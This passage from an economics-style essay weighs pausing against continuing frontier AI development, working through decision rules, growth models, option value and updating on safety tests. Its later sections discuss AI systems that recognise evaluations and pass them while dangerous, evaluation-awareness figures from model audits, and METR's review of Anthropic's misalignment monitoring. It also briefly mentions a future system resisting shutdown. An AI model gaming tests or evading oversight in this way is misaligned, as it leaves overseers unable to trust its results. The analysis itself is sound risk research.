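Under expected utility with equal weights, continuing was already worth half a point more than pausing, so any danger from pausing increases that advantage. Under smooth ambiguity aversion with a coefficient of 0.05, continuing was worth 98.3, so a known q of 1.7 percent would be enough to favor continuing, almost the same threshold as under minimax regret.

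All these thresholds assume that AI removes the whole danger. If it removes only part, the rest remains even if development continues.

| Share of q that continuing removes | Highest credible q at which maxmin switches to continuing | Highest credible q at which minimax regret switches |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 3.1% |
| Half | 21% | 6.8% |
| A quarter | 35% | 17% |
| None | Never | Never |

The table allows any credible p to occur with any credible q. When continuing removes all of q, correlation between the two dangers doesn't change the maxmin threshold, because the value of continuing then depends only on p and the value of pausing only on q. But it can change the minimax regret threshold, which would rise from 3.1 to 7.5 percent if, for example, a pause were dangerous only when the 5 percent forecast is right. Correlation can also change the maxmin threshold when AI removes only part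 of q. If continuing removes half of q, and a high p occurs only when a pause would be safe, the maxmin threshold stays at 12 percent instead of rising to 21, because a high p and a high q never occur together.

A rival makes the risks of pausing and continuing strongly correlated, because the same uncertainty about AI affects both. Suppose that if the government pauses, a rival has an even chance of building the same AI with the same care. Then q is half of p, or 0.5, 2.5 or 10 percent. Under the worst forecast, pausing is worth 90 and continuing is worth 88, so maxmin still favours pausing. But the largest regret from pausing is 9.4, compared with 2 from continuing. If the rival's AI would be twice as dangerous, q equals p and continuing is better under all three forecasts.

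This calculation leaves out the benefits of the rival's AI and assumes that continuing stops the rival from building it. If the rival would build it anyway, the last row of the table applies, and q gives the government no reason to continue.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most developed argument against halting technological development. It distinguishes state risk, which comes from having dangerous technologies, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, pose a state risk because they remain dangerous as long as they exist.

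Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly danger at that level and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. Total risk over all time is

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

and the chance of surviving is exp(−X). Dividing by speed gives the time spent at each level, so faster progress means less exposure. If a dangerous stage lasts 100 years and carries a 0.1 percent yearly risk, the total risk is 9.5 percent. If society gets through the same stage in 50 years, it is 4.9 percent. If society stays there forever, catastrophe is eventually certain.

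But hurrying helps only if society eventually becomes safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth can bring this about because richer people, like Jones's planner, will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the danger first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve after the similar curve proposed for pollution. Long-run survival is possible only if γ exceeds 1 and society is able to reduce the danger by keeping consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety.

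Their numerical illustration starts from a current catastrophe risk of 0.1 percent a year and gives about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, while permanent stagnation reduces it to zero. The model therefore gives a much stronger argument against stopping forever than against a ten-year delay.

The result also depends on everything speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools and policies improve with time, regardless of growth, and scale the danger by 1/(1 + t)² after t years. Humanity may then survive if dangerous technology grows more slowly than 1 + t, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster. AI development could resemble this case if capabilities respond to investment but safety research needs time. A reader commenting on an earlier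 draft, *Existential risk and economic growth*, raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, which would make slower growth safer.

Transition risk weakens the case for speed further. Suppose that doubling the pace of development multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ and halves the number of dangerous years. Without any safety policy, total risk then changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). With ζ = 1, as in Jones's models, speed doesn't affect total risk. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles it. With a good policy response, speed can reduce total risk even when ζ is above 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society has started making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces total risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly those sacrifices reduce danger. Their illustrative values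 of β = 2 and γ = 1.5 give a limit of 5. But they warn that the formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety effort protects against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for pandemics works that way, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

If all the danger comes from developing new technology, stopping is the safest course. Once a risky technology exists, however, the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive, according to the abstract of the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes this to undermine the case for technological pauses in general. That goes too far, because a pause on frontier AI slows one technology while medicine, energy and safety research can continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result is no argument against regulating the use of risky technologies,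 and that bad policy could overturn the result.

A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised the objection that matters most for AI, which is that if the risk is low now and its peak is very high, staying where we are may be better than moving towards the peak faster. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a paused world would take 223 years to accumulate the 20 percent risk in the most pessimistic forecast. But if people eventually build AI anyway, the delay helps only if it lowers the peak.

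Others dispute whether wealth will reduce the danger at all. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that in the original 2020 model the danger comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model, in which technology drives the danger, answers his objection. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that richer societies put more weight on safety but concludes that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth. It adds that if transformative AI is near, spending a few years developing protective technologies first could be quite valuable.

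### Miracles as well as disasters

Delay could also forfeit an enormous benefit of unknown probability. Sunstein calls such outcomes "miracles" and suggests that they may be a mirror image of worst-case scenarios. A regulator who treats an uncertain chance of disaster as a reason to act also has a reason to hesitate when a miracle is possible. Rowell, in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, points out that policymakers have a large literature on managing catastrophes but nothing comparable on extreme benefits such as a cure for cancer.

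Unlike minimax regret, maxmin counts speculative disasters but not speculative benefits. Suppose, as before, that safe AI might be worth 10,000 instead of 110, and that a pause would lose the chance of the higher value forever. If zero is one of the credible probabilities of the higher value, maxmin uses zero, and the possibility has no effect on the decision. Minimax regret counts the loss, and a credible chance of only about 1 in 3,200 would be enough to make continuing the better choice.

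This asymmetry has some justification, because extinction also removes every later chance of a miracle, whereas a society that misses one now may get it later.

### What the delay buys

The usual reply to these arguments is that a pause, unlike extinction, can be reversed. The running example has understated the strength of this reply by treating a pause as permanent. Suppose instead that the government pauses, safety research halves all three forecasts, and development then resumes. Ignoring the benefits lost during the pause, this plan is worth 99 under the worst forecast if the pause itself is safe. The government should now choose to continue development immediately only if the highest credible q exceeds 11.1 percent under maxmin, or 10.6 percent under minimax regret. The two rules nearly agree because pausing no longer means giving up the benefits of AI.

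The possibility that the pause becomes permanent matters little here. Even if the pause were certain to be permanent, its largest regret would be the original 8.9. Permanence would matter far more if safe AI were worth 141, because the government would then be giving up much longer lives.

But if research makes no progress during the pause, the forecasts do not change and the pause only adds q. Continuing immediately is then at least as good in every case, so the argument from reversibility depends on research making progress during the pause. Bostrom expects research to be most productive once a highly capable system exists and researchers can test it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom regards Bostrom's position as accelerationism and calls it abhorrent in present circumstances.

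The best delay also depends on whose survival counts. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic model, which adds up the expected remaining years of people alive today, the best delay is about eight months. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs AI risk against the background risk to humanity. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI had fallen below 1 percent. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

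### When both sides can name a disaster

Speculative dangers on the two sides cancel out only if they are about equally likely and equally bad, and having no idea how large either danger is gives no reason to think they are. The alternative is to include both, but then the decision rules may no longer be useful. If p and q could each be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, both options have a worst-case value of zero, so maxmin ranks them equally. Minimax regret favours continuing, because its largest regret is 100 and that of pausing is 110. That difference comes only from the assumption that safe AI is worth ten points more than a world without it.

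This is an old problem for precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) asked whether the precautionary principle gives any helpful guidance, although he accepted its weaker versions, under which a lack of decisive evidence is only ruled out as a reason to refuse to regulate. He later warned that eliminating one worst case can create new uncertain risks. If a government counts every imaginable danger on one side of a decision, it encourages opponents to invent a worse one on the other.

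The best protection is to hold p and q to the same standard. Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe during a pause should explain how it would happen, why continuing would prevent it and how long the pause would last. By that standard, the background dangers look too small to determine whether a short pause is safer than continuing. Even at 0.1 percent a year, a hundred times the estimate for nuclear war from *The Precipice*, the risk over five years would be 0.5 percent. It would take 31 years to reach 3.1 percent and 128 years to reach 12 percent. The case that a pause of a few years is more dangerous than continuing therefore has to rest mainly on a careless rival, new dangers that arise during the pause, or harm caused by the pause itself.

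## Deciding whether to act before the evidence arrives

A government that pauses AI may learn something in the meantime. Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, the prospect of better evidence does not justify putting off expensive precautions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

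Economists have identified three effects that could justify acting early. Irreversibility makes it valuable to keep options open. The prospect of learning can make people want to prepare, even if they can reverse every choice. Ambiguity aversion can favour early action even if nobody expects to learn anything. The first two effects don't require ambiguity aversion, so they matter even to someone who follows Savage's expected utility theory.

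### Keeping the option to stop

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices such as whether to build on a wilderness. People can still build on the land later if they preserve it now, but they can't restore the wilderness once they build. When people may later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit because it lets them act on what they learn. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but not risk aversion.

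Suppose continuing AI development is irreversible, and research during a pause will reveal which of the three forecasts is right. The government will then continue if the answer is 1 or 5 percent and stay paused if it is 20 percent. With equal weights, pausing first is worth

(108.9 + 104.5 + 100) / 3 = 104.5.

Continuing immediately is worth 100.5, so the option to wait is worth 4 points. The government should pause first if the delay loses fewer than 4 points, even though continuing has higher expected utility than pausing forever. If research has only a one-in-four chance of revealing the answer, the option is worth 1 point.

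Evidence has no option value unless it could change the decision. If safe AI is worth 141 instead of 110, continuing is better under all three forecasts, so finding out which is right is worth nothing, though research that makes AI safer would still be worth something. A pause might also become permanent whatever the research finds, which would remove the option to continue later. But if the delay itself causes no loss, pausing first remains better in the original example unless the chance of a permanent pause exceeds about 90 percent.

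A pause of fixed length gives up some of the ability to respond to new information. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2019) models a planner whose actions accumulate until they pass an unknown tipping point, after which catastrophe becomes more likely. If the planner can't tell whether the tipping point has passed, plans become inconsistent over time, because the planner will later want to do more than the original plan allows. A precautionary law that fixes the level of activity for some period would bind the future planner to that level. Guillouet and Martimort find that such a law is never optimal, because it prevents the planner from using information that arrives in the meantime.

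That result supports basing the end of a pause on evidence rather than a fixed date. It gives weaker support for not pausing at all, because catastrophe is eventually certain in their model and restraint can only delay it.

### When better science justifies more caution today

Many harms build up gradually, and people can later cut back on the activities that cause them. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether the prospect of better science should make a society more careful about such harms today.

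In the first of two periods, society consumes an amount c₁ of a product that may turn out to be toxic. A fraction k of it is still harmful in the second period. Scientists then provide a signal about the toxicity, x, and society chooses its second-period consumption, c₂. The damage is x × (kc₁ + c₂). Society therefore chooses c₁ to maximise

u(c₁) + E[ max over c₂ of E( v(c₂ − x(kc₁ + c₂)) given the signal ) ],

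where u and v are the utility functions for the two periods. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face the same risk today, one of which expects a more informative signal.

The better-informed society has a reason to worry less. It will consume freely if the product is safe and cut back if it isn't, so it expects to be better off. But it also has a reason to prepare, because its future consumption depends on what the scientists find and is therefore more variable.

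Two features of the utility function determine which reason is stronger. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future motivates people to save.

For small risks, a short calculation shows how the two compare. Let m be the average net benefit of consuming one more unit in the second period, and s² the variance of that benefit. The best exposure to the risk is about m/(s²A). At that exposure, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is approximately

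v′ × [1 + (m²/s²) × (P/(2A) − 1)].

A better signal makes m vary more from one signal to another, which raises the average of m². If P is greater than 2A, this makes extra future consumption more valuable, so society should consume less today, and if P is less than 2A, it should consume more.

With constant relative risk aversion, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition P > 2A becomes γ < 1. The prospect of better science has no effect on the case for early prevention under log utility, where γ = 1, and makes early prevention less worthwhile when γ is above 1.

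Gollier and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient when the risk is small, when there are only two possible levels of damage, or when the utility function belongs to a family that includes constant relative risk aversion. For any function outside that family, the condition is not sufficient for every risk, because better science is a reason to consume less today under some risks and more under others.

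So far, society can adjust freely in the second period. Gollier and colleagues then add an irreversibility constraint, under which c₂ can't be negative, so society can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. This brings back the value of keeping options open, which favours caution. The two effects reinforce each other when γ is below 1 and conflict when it is above 1.

In the paper's numerical example, when γ = 0.5, a signal that moves the odds between two levels of damage from 50–50 to 70–30 reduces c₁ from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. When γ = 2, better signals raise c₁ without the constraint. With the constraint, small improvements can lower c₁ and larger ones raise it.

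Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad in which a society that controls emissions today must control at least as much tomorrow. In that case, the value of keeping options open can favour fewer precautions. A treaty banning advanced AI would raise the same problem if it were very hard to repeal.

Jones's calculations for AI use values of γ between 1 and 3, where expected learning weakens the case for early prevention. Jones's planner is still more cautious about extinction when γ is higher. This is consistent with Gollier and colleagues' result, which concerns only how the prospect of better information changes caution.

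Their model also fits extinction poorly, because it assumes people will be alive to cut back in the second period. It is better suited to a harm such as growing dependence on unreliable AI systems. Keeping options open matters much more for extinction.

### Learning by waiting or by using AI

Two economic models of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions about speed, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

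*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will eventually cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, the sectors using the technology suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology has a flaw, whether or not anyone uses it.

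A sector should switch when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × (lost output from the old technology + lasting net damage from the new one),

where μ is the current probability of a flaw, λ the yearly rate at which a flaw would cause the disaster, and η the chance that the sector can't switch back. The losses are totals over all future years, discounted to the present. As μ falls, more sectors should switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

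In their illustration, μ, the probability that the new technology is flawed, starts at 20 percent. A flaw takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster, and half the sectors that have switched can't return to the old technology. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to 8.4 percent, and after 40 years it falls to 3.3 percent. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

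In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its capabilities. With future damage discounted at 4 percent a year, permanent damage is equivalent to about 71 years of damage at today's level if growth is 2.6 percent, and 500 years if growth is 3.8 percent. The benefits lost by delaying a few years are small by comparison. In sectors where the technology's benefits exceed its damage even after a disaster, a better technology should spread faster.

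Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and considers what happens if people can learn only by using AI. The model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b, but if AI is harmful, it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use a harmful AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second, and at full adoption they are certain to.

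If the planner can reverse adoption, learning by use is a reason to adopt AI sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of b = 1 per period, harmful AI also causes damage of d = 5 per period, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 20 percent. With learning by use, the limit rises to about 32 percent, because the first period shows whether AI is harmful and the planner can stop using it in the second if it is.

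The table shows how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period. In the last column, laboratory research has a 50 percent chance of detecting a harm. (The figures come from Gans's payoff equations, because some of the formulas printed in the manuscript contain algebraic slips.)

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
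|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 0 |
| 22% | 0 | 100% | 44% | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When people learn by using AI but can't reverse adoption, an optimistic planner should slow down and a mildly pessimistic one should try some AI to learn more. If a laboratory can provide the information instead, both should wait. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that commissioned the study, says that slowing AI doesn't make sense when people can't assess the harms without real use, but that this depends on whether they can reverse adoption.

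### When the first evidence is the catastrophe

Neither model describes extinction. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and points out that earlier technologies raised similar worries. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output, and in their model the economy continues after the disaster. They also warn that their results depend on assuming risk neutrality.

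Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption of irreversibility suits extinction, but their assumption about learning doesn't. Twenty years without a disaster is no evidence about an AI system that nobody has built. During a complete pause, people can learn only from research, which may not carry over to more capable systems. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, which is more plausible for disinformation than for loss of control. They also acknowledge that early use might produce information or increase the danger.

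Gans's assumption is more realistic in that some dangers may appear only when people run a system. But using AI to learn about a harm is valuable because people can stop after bad news, and they can't stop after extinction. Survivors may become more confident that AI is safe, but this doesn't reduce the risk they already took.

The argument for learning by use therefore depends on warnings. Suppose a fraction w of would-be catastrophes give a clear warning first, and the government responds by stopping safely, which is worth 100. Continuing is then worth

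110 × (1 − p) + 100 × w × p,

and the breakeven probability is 10/(110 − 100w). Without warnings it is 9.1 percent, as before. If half of all would-be catastrophes give a warning, it is 16.7 percent. To justify continuing under the 20 percent forecast, at least 60 percent of them would have to give a warning that the government recognises and acts on in time.

This favours learning from weaker systems where their failures stay small. It also makes how small failures relate to catastrophic ones more important than the total amount of experience with AI. Millions of people using a chatbot may reveal much about its effect on jobs but very little about whether a much more capable successor would resist being shut down. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning from both time and use, which seems closer to the real choice than either model alone.

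### Does precaution forbid every option?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule. Under this rule, nobody should take an action that might cause irreversible global ruin unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and those who propose the action must provide the proof. They applied the rule to genetically modified crops, but an AI catastrophe would also be global and irreversible.

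They offer three main arguments:

- Small risks of ruin add up. A one-in-10,000 chance looks acceptable once, but after 10,000 repetitions the chance of ruin is 63 percent.
- Ruin lasts forever, so its cost is infinite. Multiplying an infinite cost by any positive probability gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.
- Evidence of ruin comes too late to prevent it. Someone who doubts the scientific models should therefore be more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

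The argument about repetition works only if the risks keep coming and don't shrink fast enough. If the risk started at one in 10,000 and halved each time, the total risk would never exceed one in 5,000. A society that developed AI once and then became safer might be in that position. The argument is much stronger against accepting a small risk of extinction with every new model, since a company can call each release a one-off.

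Critics often object that precaution would forbid everything, because nothing is completely safe, not even crossing the road. The argument from infinite cost is the most open to this objection. Taleb and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle doesn't apply to crossing the road, because a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to the rest of humanity. For the same reason, they would use ordinary cost–benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, whose accidents stay local.

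That reply deals with crossing the road but not with an AI pause, which also carries some risk of extinction. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, pausing and not pausing both have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't rank them.

When choosing how to act, Taleb and colleagues prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new intervention, because interventions can create new systemic risks. By that standard, pausing AI is better than building a superintelligence to protect us from pandemics. They trust the natural world because it has survived for billions of years, but that record gives little reassurance about nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about eighty years.

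One could repair the argument by dropping the infinite loss and choosing the option with the lowest total probability of ruin. Suppose the background danger is 0.1 percent a year and AI would remove it completely. A pause would become riskier than continuing after about 10 years if the 1 percent forecast is right, or about 51 years if the 5 percent forecast is. This rule no longer forbids everything, but it gives no weight to any benefit except survival, so it would reject a cure for every disease if accepting it raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

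Sunstein, who argued that the broad precautionary principle leads to paralysis, has proposed two narrower principles. Under the one for irreversible harms, governments should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later, while they learn more. This avoids paralysis because the option has a finite price. In the running example, the option is worth up to 4 points if research will identify the right forecast. Any irreversible losses from waiting count towards the option's cost.

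For catastrophic harms, Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst cases, partly because people tend to underestimate very large losses and politicians tend to put off costly measures whose benefits lie far in the future. This approach doesn't forbid every option either, as long as the government also considers the catastrophes its precautions might cause. But when both options could end in catastrophe, the government would still need one of the earlier decision rules to determine how much to spend on protection.

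## Updating the decision as evidence arrives

Waiting for evidence helps only if the government knows how to use it. Bayes' rule is enough if the government starts with a single prior, but if it starts with a set of priors, it must also decide whether evidence can remove a prior from the set or only revise it.

### Revising forecasts or discarding them

Suppose an AI system passes a safety test with probability 0.9 if continuing is safe and 0.5 if continuing would end in catastrophe. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.5/0.9 after a pass and by 0.5/0.1 after a failure. Full Bayesian updating revises every forecast this way and keeps them all.

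| | Before testing | One pass | Two independent passes | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Middle forecaster | 5% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 20.8% |
| Pessimist | 20% | 12.2% | 7.2% | 55.6% |
| Worst-case value of continuing (pausing = 100) | 88 | 96.6 | 102.1 | 48.9 |

Maxmin expected utility favours staying paused after the first pass, because the pessimist's forecast is still above the 9.1 percent breakeven, and favours resuming after the second. Minimax regret favours resuming after the first pass, because the midpoint of the lowest and highest forecasts is then 6.4 percent, which is below the breakeven.

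The main alternative, maximum likelihood updating, first discards every prior except the one that made the observed result most likely. The optimist gave the first pass a probability of 89.6 percent, the middle forecaster 88 percent and the pessimist 82 percent. The government would therefore keep only the optimist's forecast and resume after one pass, which is a drastic response to a result the pessimist also expected.

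Some rules fall between these extremes. The rule in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2021) keeps the priors that made the evidence likely enough and applies Bayes' rule to those. The rule in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng 2019) shrinks the whole set towards the best-fitting priors before updating. If the government moves the pessimist's 20 percent just over a quarter of the way towards the optimist's 1 percent, maxmin favours resuming after a single pass.

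With AI, the government has a good reason to keep the pessimist, because the tests all concern one system, which is either safe or not. A long run of passes may show that the system is safe, but a 20 percent forecast could still have been reasonable beforehand. Suppose the government discards any forecaster who gave the evidence less than 80 percent of the probability that the best forecaster gave it. The pessimist would survive any number of passes, because the pessimist's probability never falls below about 81 percent of the best forecaster's.

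### Passes that share a weakness

A second pass is weaker evidence of safety if the same flaw could explain both passes. After the first pass, the pessimist puts the probability that the system is dangerous at 12.2 percent. A second pass lowers this below the breakeven only if a dangerous system that passed the first test has less than a 65 percent chance of passing the second. If it would certainly pass again, the second pass does not lower the probability.

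More testing may not solve this. Suppose 30 percent of dangerous systems can recognise every test and always pass. The other 70 percent pass each test 29 percent of the time, so the overall pass rate for dangerous systems on a single test is still 50 percent. The pessimist's probability that the system is dangerous falls to 9.8 percent after three passes. It then starts to rise, because safe systems fail one test in ten and are therefore less likely to produce a long run of passes than systems that recognise the tests. After twelve passes in a row, the probability is 21 percent, higher than before testing began.

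Models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results harder to interpret. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored high for the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice, up from 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can say how often a dangerous model would pass the tests.

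### When experts dispute what a pass means

The example assumes that everyone accepts the figures of 0.9 and 0.5. In Hansen and Sargent's terms, the forecasters disagree about the prior but agree about the likelihood. If they accept the 0.9 but not the 0.5, the number of independent passes that maxmin requires depends on the highest credible pass rate for a dangerous system.

| Highest credible pass rate for a dangerous system | Independent passes needed to resume |
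|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 90% or more | Never |

At 90 percent, dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, so the test is useless. Above that, a pass is slightly bad news.

A developer who designs the tests might benefit from keeping their accuracy unclear. Cheng examines an example from other economists in which a sender uses an ambiguous signal to influence a receiver who updates every prior. The sender does better than with any unambiguous signal, but this advantage disappears if the receiver gives even slightly less credence to priors that fit the evidence badly. Cheng then constructs a different ambiguous signal that helps the sender whichever of these updating rules the receiver uses. A regulator therefore can't rely on an updating rule for protection, and has good reason to measure the tests' error rates itself.

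### Evidence that makes the range wider

If the pass rate for dangerous systems could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent, testing widens the disagreement between forecasts whatever the result, an effect statisticians call dilation. Before the test, the forecasts ran from 1 to 20 percent. They run from 0.6 to 20.9 percent after a pass and from 0.5 to 55.6 percent after a failure.

Dilation can upset a decision even when everyone starts with the same forecast. Suppose all the experts put the risk at 5 percent, so continuing is worth 104.5. A free test measures a pattern of activity inside the AI system and gives a high or low reading. Safe systems give each reading half the time. Some experts think a dangerous system would always give a high reading, and the rest think it would always give a low one.

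After a high reading, the first school puts the risk at 0.05/0.525, or 9.5 percent, and the second puts it at zero. After a low reading, the two estimates swap. Either way, the worst-case value of continuing is now 99.5, so a government using maxmin will pause.

Before the test, however, its best plan was to continue whatever the reading, because that plan was worth 104.5 under both theories. It knows beforehand that it will abandon this plan, a problem called dynamic inconsistency. If it can't commit to the plan, it should refuse the free test, and would even give up as much as 4.5 points to avoid seeing the result.

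Maximum likelihood updating doesn't help, because each reading is more likely under the theory that makes it alarming. A government that follows Savage and gives the two schools equal weight still puts the risk at 5 percent after either reading, so it continues. Under expected utility, free information can't make a decision worse, because the decision-maker can ignore it.

The problem doesn't arise with the original safety test, where the forecasters agree on the pass rates. The plan to resume only after two passes is worth at least 101.5 under every forecast, compared with 100 for a permanent pause. After two passes, the government still wants to resume.

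### Restoring consistency, and what it costs

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that maxmin is consistent over time if the set of priors is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of a credible probability for the next piece of evidence and a credible probability of catastrophe after each possible result.

In the example with two schools, one such combination puts the risk at 9.5 percent whether the test result is high or low, so the overall risk before the test is also 9.5 percent. Once the government includes that combination, continuing is worth only 99.5 from the start. The government therefore pauses immediately, has no reason to change its mind later and no longer minds seeing the result.

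However, the government must then treat 9.5 percent as a credible overall risk, even though every expert said 5 percent. The set also depends on which tests the government expects to run, so planning a new test could change today's decision before anybody has learned anything. These are serious drawbacks for a set that is supposed to represent what experts believe.

The government could instead update in whatever way keeps its original plan optimal, an approach that Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed in *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (2007). After either reading, for instance, it could weight the schools equally and continue. But someone who joined the government after the test might need to know the old plan before deciding what to do, even if they knew the same facts about AI.

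Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think such problems discredit ambiguity aversion as a standard of rationality. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), they argued that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. They proposed a simpler explanation, that people learn to avoid unknown odds in daily life because somebody else can often manipulate them, and then wrongly apply the same habit to an experimenter's urn.

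Marciano Siniscalchi replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that these apparently unreasonable results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. A government that foresees its own later choices can take them into account. If it turns down the test, it is knowingly giving up information in return for a commitment it couldn't otherwise make.

That reply explains the choice but does not make it attractive. A government that refused a free safety test because it feared its own reaction would struggle to defend that to the public. It would do better to ask the two schools to agree before the test on which results would count as dangerous, or to fix its response to each result by law. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's choices is a weaker objection to ambiguity aversion about AI than about urns. Developers may influence the tests, and a system that recognises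 a test can change its behaviour, so suspicion of unknown odds is not obviously misplaced.

### A low risk that the tests might have missed

A review from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to update on real evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger that the company's models might act against human interests in high-stakes settings. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for this danger rose from "very low" to "low".

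METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier AI, then reviewed this part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the quality of the safeguards or the alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

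The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

A government should use this evidence differently for the July models and for later ones. The July models' limited capabilities are a reason to lower every forecast for them, even if the tests are poor. That reason weakens as models improve, and a decision to continue development mostly concerns later models. For those, a reassuring report is useful only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a more worrying one. If the chance of a reassuring report is 90 percent for a safe model and 85 percent for a dangerous one, such a report lowers the pessimist's forecast only from 20 to 19.1 percent.

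Several arguments can also share one weakness. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger conclusion if they were independent, but a model that recognised tests could undermine more than one of them. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

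METR (2026) had already raised this concern in March, when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, and warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the assessment's results. Because the same concern applies to the reassuring conclusions of both March and August, they are not independent evidence.

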